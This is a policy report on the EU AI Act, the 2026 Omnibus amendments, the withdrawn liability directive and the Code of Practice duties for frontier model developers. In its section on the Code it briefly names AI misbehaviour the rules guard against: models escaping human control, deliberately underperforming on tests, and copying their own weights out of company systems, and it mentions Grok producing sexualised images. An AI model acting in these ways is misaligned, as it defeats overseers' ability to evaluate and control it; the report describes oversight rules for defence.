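# Consequences of the EU's regulatory retreat for global frontier AI safety norms

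## The AI Act and the idea that European rules spread

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on AI. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI ("the Omnibus") entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gave companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk uses of AI. On 2 August, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to investigate and fine the companies that build the most capable AI models.

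Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) that rules for certain high-risk systems would be delayed until December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products until August 2028. Meanwhile, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, would start enforcing the rules on those models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, points out that the rules on general-purpose models had applied since 2025, but the Commission had no means of punishing a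 company that ignored them.

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described the August step as "making Brussels the world's top AI regulator". The EU had postponed much of its AI law only a few days earlier. The two moves are largely consistent because the AI Act is in effect two laws, and the EU postponed one and enforced the other.

### Two regimes in one law

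The high-risk rules sort AI systems by use. The Act uses "system" to mean an application that someone can put to work. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring that can deny a person a loan, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written while the law was still a draft, says a seller of such a system would have to manage its risks, meet data standards, document it, record what it does, and enable human oversight. The design comes from EU product safety law. Almada and Radu (2024) explain in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the provider must ensure the system meets technical requirements before selling it, and in most cases does the checking itself.

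Under these rules, a language model that ranks job applicants is part of a high-risk system, but the same model writing restaurant menus is not. The Commission proposed grading risk by intended application in 2021, before large language models became popular in 2023. This approach works well enough for software with one purpose but badly for large language models, which have no single intended application. Almada and Radu add that a company that adapts somebody else's model for, say, a public service may lack the means to change how the model behaves. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, therefore agreed to add separate rules for general-purpose AI models.

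The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the rules apply to the model itself, regardless of its use. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training.

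A much smaller group, the providers of models that pose systemic risk, has heavier duties. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has these if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. Using 2024 figures from the research group Epoch AI, the Commission estimated that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. The law uses computation as a proxy for capability because it is easy to count. The proxy is rough, so the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evaluations of its capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can access. The threshold may change, since the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists it as under review.

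"Systemic risk" here means large-scale harm that stems from what the most advanced models can do. The European Commission's standard examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and an autonomous model that escapes human control. When enforcement began, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also listed cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

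Only the AI Act's rules for models bear directly on frontier safety, meaning the safety of models at or near the highest level of capability. Requiring the vendor of a CV-sorting tool to keep logs does not show whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. Postponing the high-risk rules may well leave job applicants and borrowers less protected, but it does not change what a developer has to test for before releasing a new model.

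The two sets of rules overlap somewhat. A developer that builds its own model into a high-risk product has to satisfy both, and a developer whose customers build such products has to give them the information they need to comply. Delay therefore probably removes some of the pressure customers would have put on developers to provide documentation. This effect is indirect, and modest compared with that of a duty to test for loss of control.

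Two features of the model rules matter for their reach outside Europe. The rules cover any provider that places a model on the EU market, free or paid, wherever the provider is based. They also start to apply before a model is on the market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computation threshold or learning that it will, and it must also assess risks that arise during development.

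### What frontier developers are expected to do

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model by standardised methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate the systemic risks they find. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

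These duties overlap with something broader than any one statute, which can go by the name of the frontier safety norm. It is the shared expectation that a frontier developer (a company training models at or near the highest level of capability) will do four things:

- assess its models for severe risks;
- publish a safety framework, a written policy on how it tests for those risks and what it does when it finds them;
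- secure its models;
- report serious incidents.

Of the four parts, the published safety framework has the weakest basis in European law. Article 55 covers assessment, security and incident reporting, but it does not require companies to publish a safety framework, and its last paragraph puts information that regulators obtain from providers, including trade secrets, under confidentiality rules. The article's closest link to publication is a clause that lets providers rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. One such code exists, the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, and its Safety and Security chapter is meant only for systemic-risk models.

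Frontier AI safety norms can come from many sources, including companies' own policies and other countries' laws, so a developer in California may publish a safety framework for reasons unrelated to EU rules. EU rules affect global norms to the extent that they change what companies and governments do elsewhere, and there is a well-developed theory of how that happens.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford of Columbia University named the theory in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), where she argued that the EU can regulate markets far beyond its borders without negotiating with anyone. In the de facto form of the effect, a company that must follow an EU rule to sell in Europe follows it everywhere, because one standard costs less than several. In the de jure form, other governments pass laws resembling the EU's.

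The de facto form often produces the de jure one. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, describes how exporters who have already paid to meet the European standard lobby their own governments to adopt it, so that domestic rivals have to bear the same cost. Governments also have their own reasons to copy EU laws, which are detailed and come in many languages, making them convenient templates for a country with a small civil service. The rules can spread in these ways even if foreigners dislike them. Companies would often prefer laxer rules but comply because leaving the European market would cost more. The EU also uses treaties and trade conditions, but these need another party's agreement.

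The usual example of European rules spreading is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. Many websites around the world ask visitors to consent to cookies and data processing, which Brookings traces to the GDPR and an older EU privacy directive. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) reports that companies such as Apple and Google adopted GDPR standards worldwide, and that the law inspired California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's of 2020.

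This precedent calls for caution. Foreign governments had a particular reason to align with the GDPR because doing so helped keep personal data flowing to and from Europe. The AI Act's rules on models offer them no comparable benefit. Almada and Radu also mention persistent problems with enforcing EU data protection law. The text of a rule, or the pop-up windows it leads to, can spread much faster than the protection it is meant to provide.

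Bradford does not claim that every EU rule travels. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. Market size. The regulating jurisdiction must have a consumer market so large and rich that global companies cannot afford to leave it. The EU has about 450 million consumers.
2. Regulatory capacity. It must have institutions with the expertise and authority to turn that market into influence.
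3. Stringent standards. It must have the political will to write strict rules. A company that satisfies the strictest regulator will usually satisfy the others, so a lax rule has nothing to export.
4. Inelastic targets. The rules must fall on something that cannot move away. Capital can leave for a friendlier jurisdiction, but consumers stay where they are, and a company that wants to sell to them has to accept the local law.
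5. Non-divisibility. Companies must find it impossible, or not worth the trouble, to run one version of their product or conduct for Europe and another for everyone else.

Non-divisibility matters most in the theory because it explains why some companies follow one rule worldwide and others take advantage of looser regimes. The obstacle to following different rules in different regions may be legal, because two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in the next. It may be technical, when engineers cannot easily separate the service by region, or economic, when splitting production would forfeit economies of scale. Some companies could split their product but choose not to, because they don't want customers elsewhere to think they get less protection than Europeans.

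Almada and Radu applied the five conditions to the AI Act in February 2024 and found that its rules on AI models met them fairly well. Few companies can afford to train the models these rules cover, and those that can might find a separate European version too expensive. Developers also cannot easily avoid the rules, because a computation threshold or a Commission decision determines whether a model poses systemic risk, whereas a company can sometimes declare that its own product falls outside the high-risk category. These arguments were based on the structure of the market and made before any developer had to comply, so evidence is needed to establish whether developers actually use the same safety practices in every market.

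A European retreat would weaken the spread of EU rules by reducing regulatory capacity and stringency, since the size of the market stays the same. Bradford partly anticipated this in *Exporting Standards*, which argues that foreign governments can do little to check the EU's regulatory power and that any limits will probably come from inside the EU. Bradford had in mind the euro crisis and a backlash that might return powers to the member states. The recitals to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), instead attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Taken at face value, that is an admission of insufficient regulatory capacity, at least for the high-risk rules.

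### What researchers predicted for AI

Before the Omnibus, researchers disagreed about how far the AI Act would spread. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively predicted that parts of it would spread both de facto and de jure, and thought the de facto effect particularly likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. Brookings predicted a limited effect, strong for AI in internationally traded products and on worldwide platforms such as LinkedIn but weak for software that vendors build for local customers.

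Almada and Radu expected the Act to become a global standard in some areas and feared the result. They argued that a law modelled on product safety protects fundamental rights poorly, and that countries copying it would import that weakness, a "Brussels side-effect". In August 2025, Crum doubted that the EU would set the standard at all. He wrote that "experimentalist governance" was more likely, in which jurisdictions facing the same uncertainty try out their own rules, watch each other's results and borrow selectively.

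The two earliest forecasts are easy to misapply now because both dealt with a draft that had no separate regime for general-purpose models. Brookings examined high-risk products, high-risk services and transparency notices. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that there might also be a de facto effect on "foundation models", an earlier name for much the same thing, and that legislators might add rules for them, but most of their analysis concerned the high-risk category. The part of the Act they expected to spread is largely the part that the EU has since postponed. The delay weakens their forecast but provides little evidence either way about frontier models.

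Almada and Radu were able to consider the model rules, and counted them among the provisions most likely to spread because in February 2024 the rules were stricter than the practice of other jurisdictions. That reasoning holds only until another large jurisdiction writes comparable rules for frontier developers. After that, a company may comply in Europe and elsewhere without Europe being the reason.

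Crum's prediction is harder to test because Crum treats experimentalism and the Brussels effect as points on a spectrum. The difference ought to show in who borrows from whom. Companies and legislatures elsewhere adjust to European rules under a Brussels effect, whereas under experimentalism the EU would also revise its own rules in response to others, about as often as others copied them.

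## What the EU delayed, dropped and kept

The EU's retreat consists of two decisions. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm involving AI, and in November 2025 it proposed the amendments to the AI Act that became the Omnibus. Most of the relief went to companies that sell or use AI for purposes such as hiring or medical care. Withdrawing the liability law removed a possible source of lawsuits against frontier developers, but they still have duties under the Act, and some of their products came under closer supervision.

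### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, according to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*. It covered claims by people who have no contract with the company they are suing. These claimants normally have to prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, which is hard when the company holds the evidence and the AI system's behaviour is difficult to explain. The draft would have eased their burden of proof, allowed courts to request evidence from AI providers, and had courts presume causation in defined circumstances, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

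The AI Act imposes fines but gives victims no right to compensation. The fines are capped, whereas damages grow with the harm. Liability could therefore be a stronger incentive than fines for a developer worried about a rare but very large accident, provided that claimants could win.

The Commission said it gave up because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text, Euronews (2025) reported, but it left the file open in case Parliament and the Council wanted to do more work on it. Parliament was divided. In May 2025 its internal market committee voted 32 to 15 for an opinion rejecting the draft, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect* describes a letter in which Voss, the German conservative in charge of the file, and Benifei, an Italian social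 democrat, asked the Commission to include an updated version in its coming package of digital reforms. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, and Parliament's legal affairs committee later decided not to sue over the withdrawal.

It is unclear how much the withdrawal reduced protection. MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) summarises a study that Parliament published in July 2025. The study called for EU-wide liability rules and warned that the withdrawal would probably leave Europe with fragmented national ones, but it also judged the Commission's draft worse than no law. The directive had never applied to any company, so its withdrawal ended the prospect of new duties without changing existing ones.

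### Why the pressure grew

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness to the Commission. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, presents the Omnibus as a response to that report, which named reducing regulatory friction as one way to narrow Europe's innovation gap with the United States and China. The Budapest Declaration of November 2024 then called for a "simplification revolution". Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) counts ten packages of amendments to EU laws that the Commission introduced from February 2025 onward, the seventh of which covered the AI Act.

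By mid-2025, opponents of the Act were campaigning under the slogan "stop the clock". The lobbying that preceded the Omnibus included a letter from 46 European chief executives, according to Verdict, a business news site. Draghi joined in September 2025 with a narrower request, saying in a speech quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* that the high-risk stage "should be suspended until we better understand its drawbacks". Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter inside the Commission, wanted to undo or substantially change even the parts already in force, and had come to doubt whether AI technology should be regulated at all.

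Silicon Continent, a blog hostile to the Act, describes an American entrepreneur who was building software that adapts school lessons to each pupil. The Act treats such software as high-risk because it evaluates and steers learning, and he said he would stay out of Europe, the outcome critics had feared. This is one anecdote, but it points to a limit on the Brussels effect, since a company that never enters the European market has no European standard to apply elsewhere.

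The strongest argument for delay was that the technical standards were late. The high-risk duties are broadly worded, and companies were supposed to meet them by following harmonised standards, which are detailed technical documents from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Morrison Foerster reported that the full set might not arrive before December 2026, four months after the main duties were due to start, and that businesses say they need at least 12 months to comply with a single standard. Under the original date, companies would have had to prove compliance without the main tool for doing so. Two parliamentary committees gave the unfinished standards as their reason for backing a delay in March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

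That argument was much weaker for frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that they have no harmonised standard either. But their developers had been able to use the Code of Practice since July 2025, while sellers of high-risk systems had nothing comparable. This probably helps explain why the EU delayed the rules for high-risk systems rather than those for frontier models.

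Lobbying is harder to weigh. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, says that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 33% in two years, to €151 million a year. The figure comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence. Verdict attributes the same sum to Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, but calls it the total for 2025 to date. The sum covers lobbying on every digital law, so it doesn't show how much companies spent on the AI Act.

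The evidence of industry access is more direct. Fudan University notes that industry representatives held a large majority at the Commission's five "reality check" meetings on its digital reforms. PISM adds that the Commission proceeded without a full impact assessment, and that the US government was pressing for weaker rules too. Industry got extra time, but much less of the substantive change it wanted. Morrison Foerster called the regulatory relief in the Commission's proposal "modest at best", and Parliament and the Council then removed some of it.

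### From proposal to law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November 2025, tied the new start date for the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. The duties would have begun six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that these were available, depending on the type of system, and no later than 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council turned those outer limits into fixed dates. Fudan University reads this as a preference for legal certainty and a reluctance to let the Commission decide when the law would start. With fixed dates, companies get the whole delay even if the standards are ready early, and the duties begin on schedule even if the standards are late again.

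Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but took longer because they disagreed about products already covered by EU safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would otherwise have begun. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

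The table covers the main changes, including the withdrawn directive.

| | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Delayed** | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring or credit-scoring software | From 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2026 |
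| | National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | From August 2026 to August 2027 |
| **Dropped or cut back** | AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in October 2025 |
| | Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity | Deleted |
| | Companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | Reduced to a duty to support staff in learning |
| **Added** | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
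| | AI Office's powers over systems built on general-purpose models | Widened |
| | Fines for model suppliers that do not help makers of high-risk systems to comply | New |
| **Untouched** | Duties of general-purpose and systemic-risk model providers | In application since 2 August 2025 |
| | Start of the Commission's enforcement against those providers | 2 August 2026, as planned |

The postponement gives companies an extra 16 months to launch systems that may never have to comply with the high-risk duties. The duties do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties start, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council state in the recitals that a company that has sold even one unit by then can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. The exception is systems intended for public authorities,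 which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Legislators also narrowed parts of the high-risk regime. They moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. They specified that AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone. The Commission may now waive particular requirements for other products where sectoral law protects people equally well.

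A provider that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk category must still enter it in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to end that duty, but the final law keeps it and shortens the form. Fudan University reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected to the proposal because companies might claim the exemption too freely if nobody could see them doing it.

Small firms gained more. All small and medium-sized companies can now use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had reserved for the smallest. Companies that have just outgrown the small-business category get simplified technical documentation and lower maximum fines.

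Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a legal critique from September 2026, argues that the delay leaves the underlying problems unsolved. The standards were still unfinished, and they are meant to serve sectors as different as healthcare and law enforcement. Few certification bodies are qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once. If the critique is right, the EU may face the same choice again in 2027.

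### What changed for frontier models

The Omnibus rewrote dozens of provisions but did not amend the rules for models in Articles 51 to 55. Legislators also kept the separate clause for these rules in the article on start dates, though they changed the clauses on either side of it. Enforcement against model providers could therefore begin on schedule.

The EU tightened supervision of products that developers build on their own models. The Act already gave the AI Office a role where one company made both the model and the application, such as a chatbot built on the company's own model. The Office is now the only supervisor in such cases, and its authority extends to companies in the same corporate group. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including critical infrastructure and policing.

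Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and order access to the AI system. They can impose fines and add daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover to force it to cooperate. But they cannot enter premises outside the EU, where many frontier developers do most of their work. The Omnibus also requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but does not commit a specific sum.

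The ban on nudification apps also applies to frontier developers. Parliament and the Council added it during the negotiations, after X's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people. Besides purpose-built tools, it bars providers from selling a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards named in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. The EU in effect added a safety requirement for general-purpose products, limited to one specific harm, in the same law that postponed many other provisions.

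In a less visible change, the Omnibus introduces fines for developers that breach their duty to help customers who build their models into high-risk systems. But this duty is part of the high-risk rules, so it too will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### The deleted power over codes of practice

One deletion did weaken the model rules. Article 56(6) of the original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU by an implementing act, a binding decision that does not require new legislation. Schwab and colleagues reported that the Omnibus had removed this power, but they cited the Commission's proposal, much of which legislators went on to rewrite. The final law also removed it. The sentence is struck out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the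 Act, and the replacement paragraph in the regulation contains no similar power.

The European Parliament and Council reasoned that approving codes by a binding act was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect". This is a little circular, since general validity was the only mechanism that might have given a code more effect.

The Commission can no longer extend the Code of Practice's detailed commitments to companies that did not sign it. Losing this power did not immediately change any developer's obligations. Signatories can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, while companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the Act and must show the Commission that they comply by some other adequate means. According to Schwab and colleagues, the most detailed rules for models in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied bind only the signatories.

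The Commission still has another way to make detailed rules binding. Article 56(9), which survived the Omnibus, lets it impose common rules on all model providers if it finds a code inadequate. But to use that power against a company that refused to sign, it would first have to declare its own Code inadequate, which would undercut the companies that had signed. The loss is modest because the Commission gave up an option rather than an existing duty. It matters most where the Code is more specific than the Act, because European influence on those points now depends on developers' willingness to sign.

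### Attempts to bring liability back

The withdrawn directive returned to the debate in October 2026, when Jahangir (2026) interviewed Benifei about the gap it had left, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. By then, incidents involving AI agents had sharpened the question of who pays when a system causes harm, including during testing, before the developer has sold anything. This question affects frontier developers much more directly than the original debate did, because they run such tests.

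Members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to revive the AI liability directive, and the Commission defended withdrawing it, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). In a plenary debate on 22 October, members broadly supported international cooperation on AI but disagreed about how much responsibility the companies developing it should bear. A few days later, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the centrist groups supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were themselves divided. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said a Green member arguing for new rules.

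Even a united Parliament could not restore the directive by itself, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation of this kind. In October 2026, the Commission still stood by the withdrawal.

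## What the general-purpose AI rules require of frontier developers

Without a liability directive, the EU sets out what it expects of frontier developers in two texts. The AI Act states the duties in a few broad sentences, and the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice turns them into ten commitments with deadlines and technical detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

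### Which models the rules cover

The Act counts all the computation used to train a model, so a developer cannot stay under 10^25 operations by splitting the work into stages. The two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before training does. *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they often know early that a model will cross the threshold.

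A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to send its arguments with the notification. If they don't persuade the Commission, the model keeps its classification. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The provider can then ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

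The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only five to 15 providers would have to follow it, but the threshold may soon cover far more. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, published their statement with the chapter in *Safety & Security Chapter*. In it, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and they urge the Commission to raise the threshold or add measures of capability. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated EU AI Act of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10^25. If it stays there, the AI Office will probably have to spend time on models well behind the frontier.

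*Article 53* requires providers to document a model's training process and evaluation results, and to show the AI Office this documentation on request. Developers that release a model's weights (its numerical parameters) under an open licence are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

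Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models, does not specify how good a test has to be, how much risk is too much, or how many days a company has to report an incident. The Code sets exact deadlines for incident reports and gives partial guidance on testing, but it mostly leaves developers to decide how much risk is too much.

### From safety framework to release

A company that signs the Code must finalise its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The framework describes the company's risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier and who is responsible for managing risk. It also estimates when the company will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. The company must review the framework at least once a year,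 or sooner if, for example, a near miss suggests that it no longer works.

Signatories then have to assess every systemic-risk model for four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy or democratic processes, but can conclude that a model poses none of these. For each risk they find, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen.

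Evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Testers must be as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and must minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms to hide its abilities. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. The company uses the results to estimate the probability and severity of harm, either as a rough label such as "moderate" or as a numerical range.

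The company uses risk tiers to decide whether to release a model. For each named risk, it defines the tiers as measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and explains how it will use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and users can get around safeguards. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead, and hold back or withdraw the model where necessary.

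Safeguards might include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, or restricting access to vetted users, and they must withstand deliberate attempts to break them. Each company also names the attackers its security is meant to stop. At a minimum, these are insiders, including a model that copies its own weights out of the company's systems, and a criminal group with roughly the skill of ten experienced professionals, several months to work and a budget of up to €1 million. The Code's minimum does not include hostile states, but a company that expects them to attack must plan for them. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

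By the day of release, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report includes all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. Companies can redact the report only where national security law requires. The AI Office may let a company acting in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version. Companies generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

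The company must also bring in qualified independent evaluators before release. It can skip this if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier reference model, or if it searches early for evaluators and cannot find any. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when judging the risk. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model, and it may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow basic rules of conduct.

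The public is entitled to much less. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on drafts of the Code, wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but the Code requires this only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, includes the condition in its summary of the rules and notes that California requires large developers to publish their frameworks outright. The Code therefore supports the public part of the frontier safety norm only slightly more than the Act does.

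### Reporting a serious incident

The Code sets four deadlines for an initial report, depending on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

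METR's summary, updated in July 2026, gives the same periods. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, even indirectly, so a company that discovers a customer's misuse weeks later may still report on time. A reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report. The deadline is shorter for a cybersecurity breach than for a death, perhaps because regulators may still be able to limit the damage from a stolen model.

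Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then submit a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the resolution.

### An invented example

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans to train a model with 3 x 10^25 operations, three times the threshold. The company could tell the Commission that the model is too far behind the frontier to pose systemic risk, but assume it makes no such claim. Assume also that the model outperforms every model with downloadable weights, so the security commitment applies.

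| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The company commits the computing power and so knows that the model will cross the threshold |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 12 April | Last day to finalise the safety framework, if the company notified on 15 March |
| 19 April | Last day to give the AI Office the framework, if the company finalised it on 12 April |
| 4 August | Independent evaluators start work, with 20 business days before release |
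| 1 September | The company releases the model and gives the AI Office its Model Report |
| 6 October | The company discovers that intruders have copied the weights |
| 11 October | Initial incident report due |
| 8 November | Update due |
| 3 December | The company resolves the incident |
| 1 February 2028 | Final report due |

The theft would also be a reason to review the framework and update the Model Report, because the company justified the release on the assumption that its security would hold. If the thieves used the model to knock out a power grid, the company would have to report the disruption within two days of learning or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved.

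The Act sets only the notification deadline, which is "without undue delay". A company that had not signed the Code would still have to report the theft on those terms, but no legal text would define them as five days.

### How binding the Code is

Signing the voluntary Code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. Under Articles 53 and 55, regulators presume that a company complies only if it follows a harmonised standard, and none exists yet for these models. Papadatos's claim that signatories gain this "presumption of conformity" conflicts with those Articles. The Code's objectives, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

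A company that refuses to sign might argue that Article 55 requires less than the Code does, and nobody can yet be sure it would lose. The Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the model rules, but its *General FAQ* says that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until the court rules, the Code is the most detailed guide to what the Commission is likely to accept, so even non-signatories have a reason to follow it closely.

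### How the text changed during drafting

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the work on the safety chapter, with six vice-chairs. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

The text became leaner over successive drafts. The second draft attached performance indicators to its commitments, but the final version has none. The number of commitments for providers of systemic-risk models fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final version. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the main aims of that round as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text and adding essential details.

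A shorter list can impose the same duties, because one commitment can absorb several others. The loss of the indicators is better evidence that the duties became weaker, since the indicators could have given the AI Office something concrete to check. The exceptions in the final text, such as the condition on publishing summaries, probably affect what companies do more than the number of commitments does.

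The chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Leading members of the European Parliament described the Code as a compromise that kept the core protections despite intense lobbying. Papadatos called it a massive step in the right direction but listed several gaps.

### What was new in 2025

Leading developers already did much of this. Several had safety frameworks, and many published model cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results. Papadatos likened the Code's two main documents to these frameworks and model cards. Companies were also already comparing test results with capability thresholds they had set themselves. The Code took much of its structure from industry practice, so a developer that follows such a framework outside Europe may be continuing its own policy.

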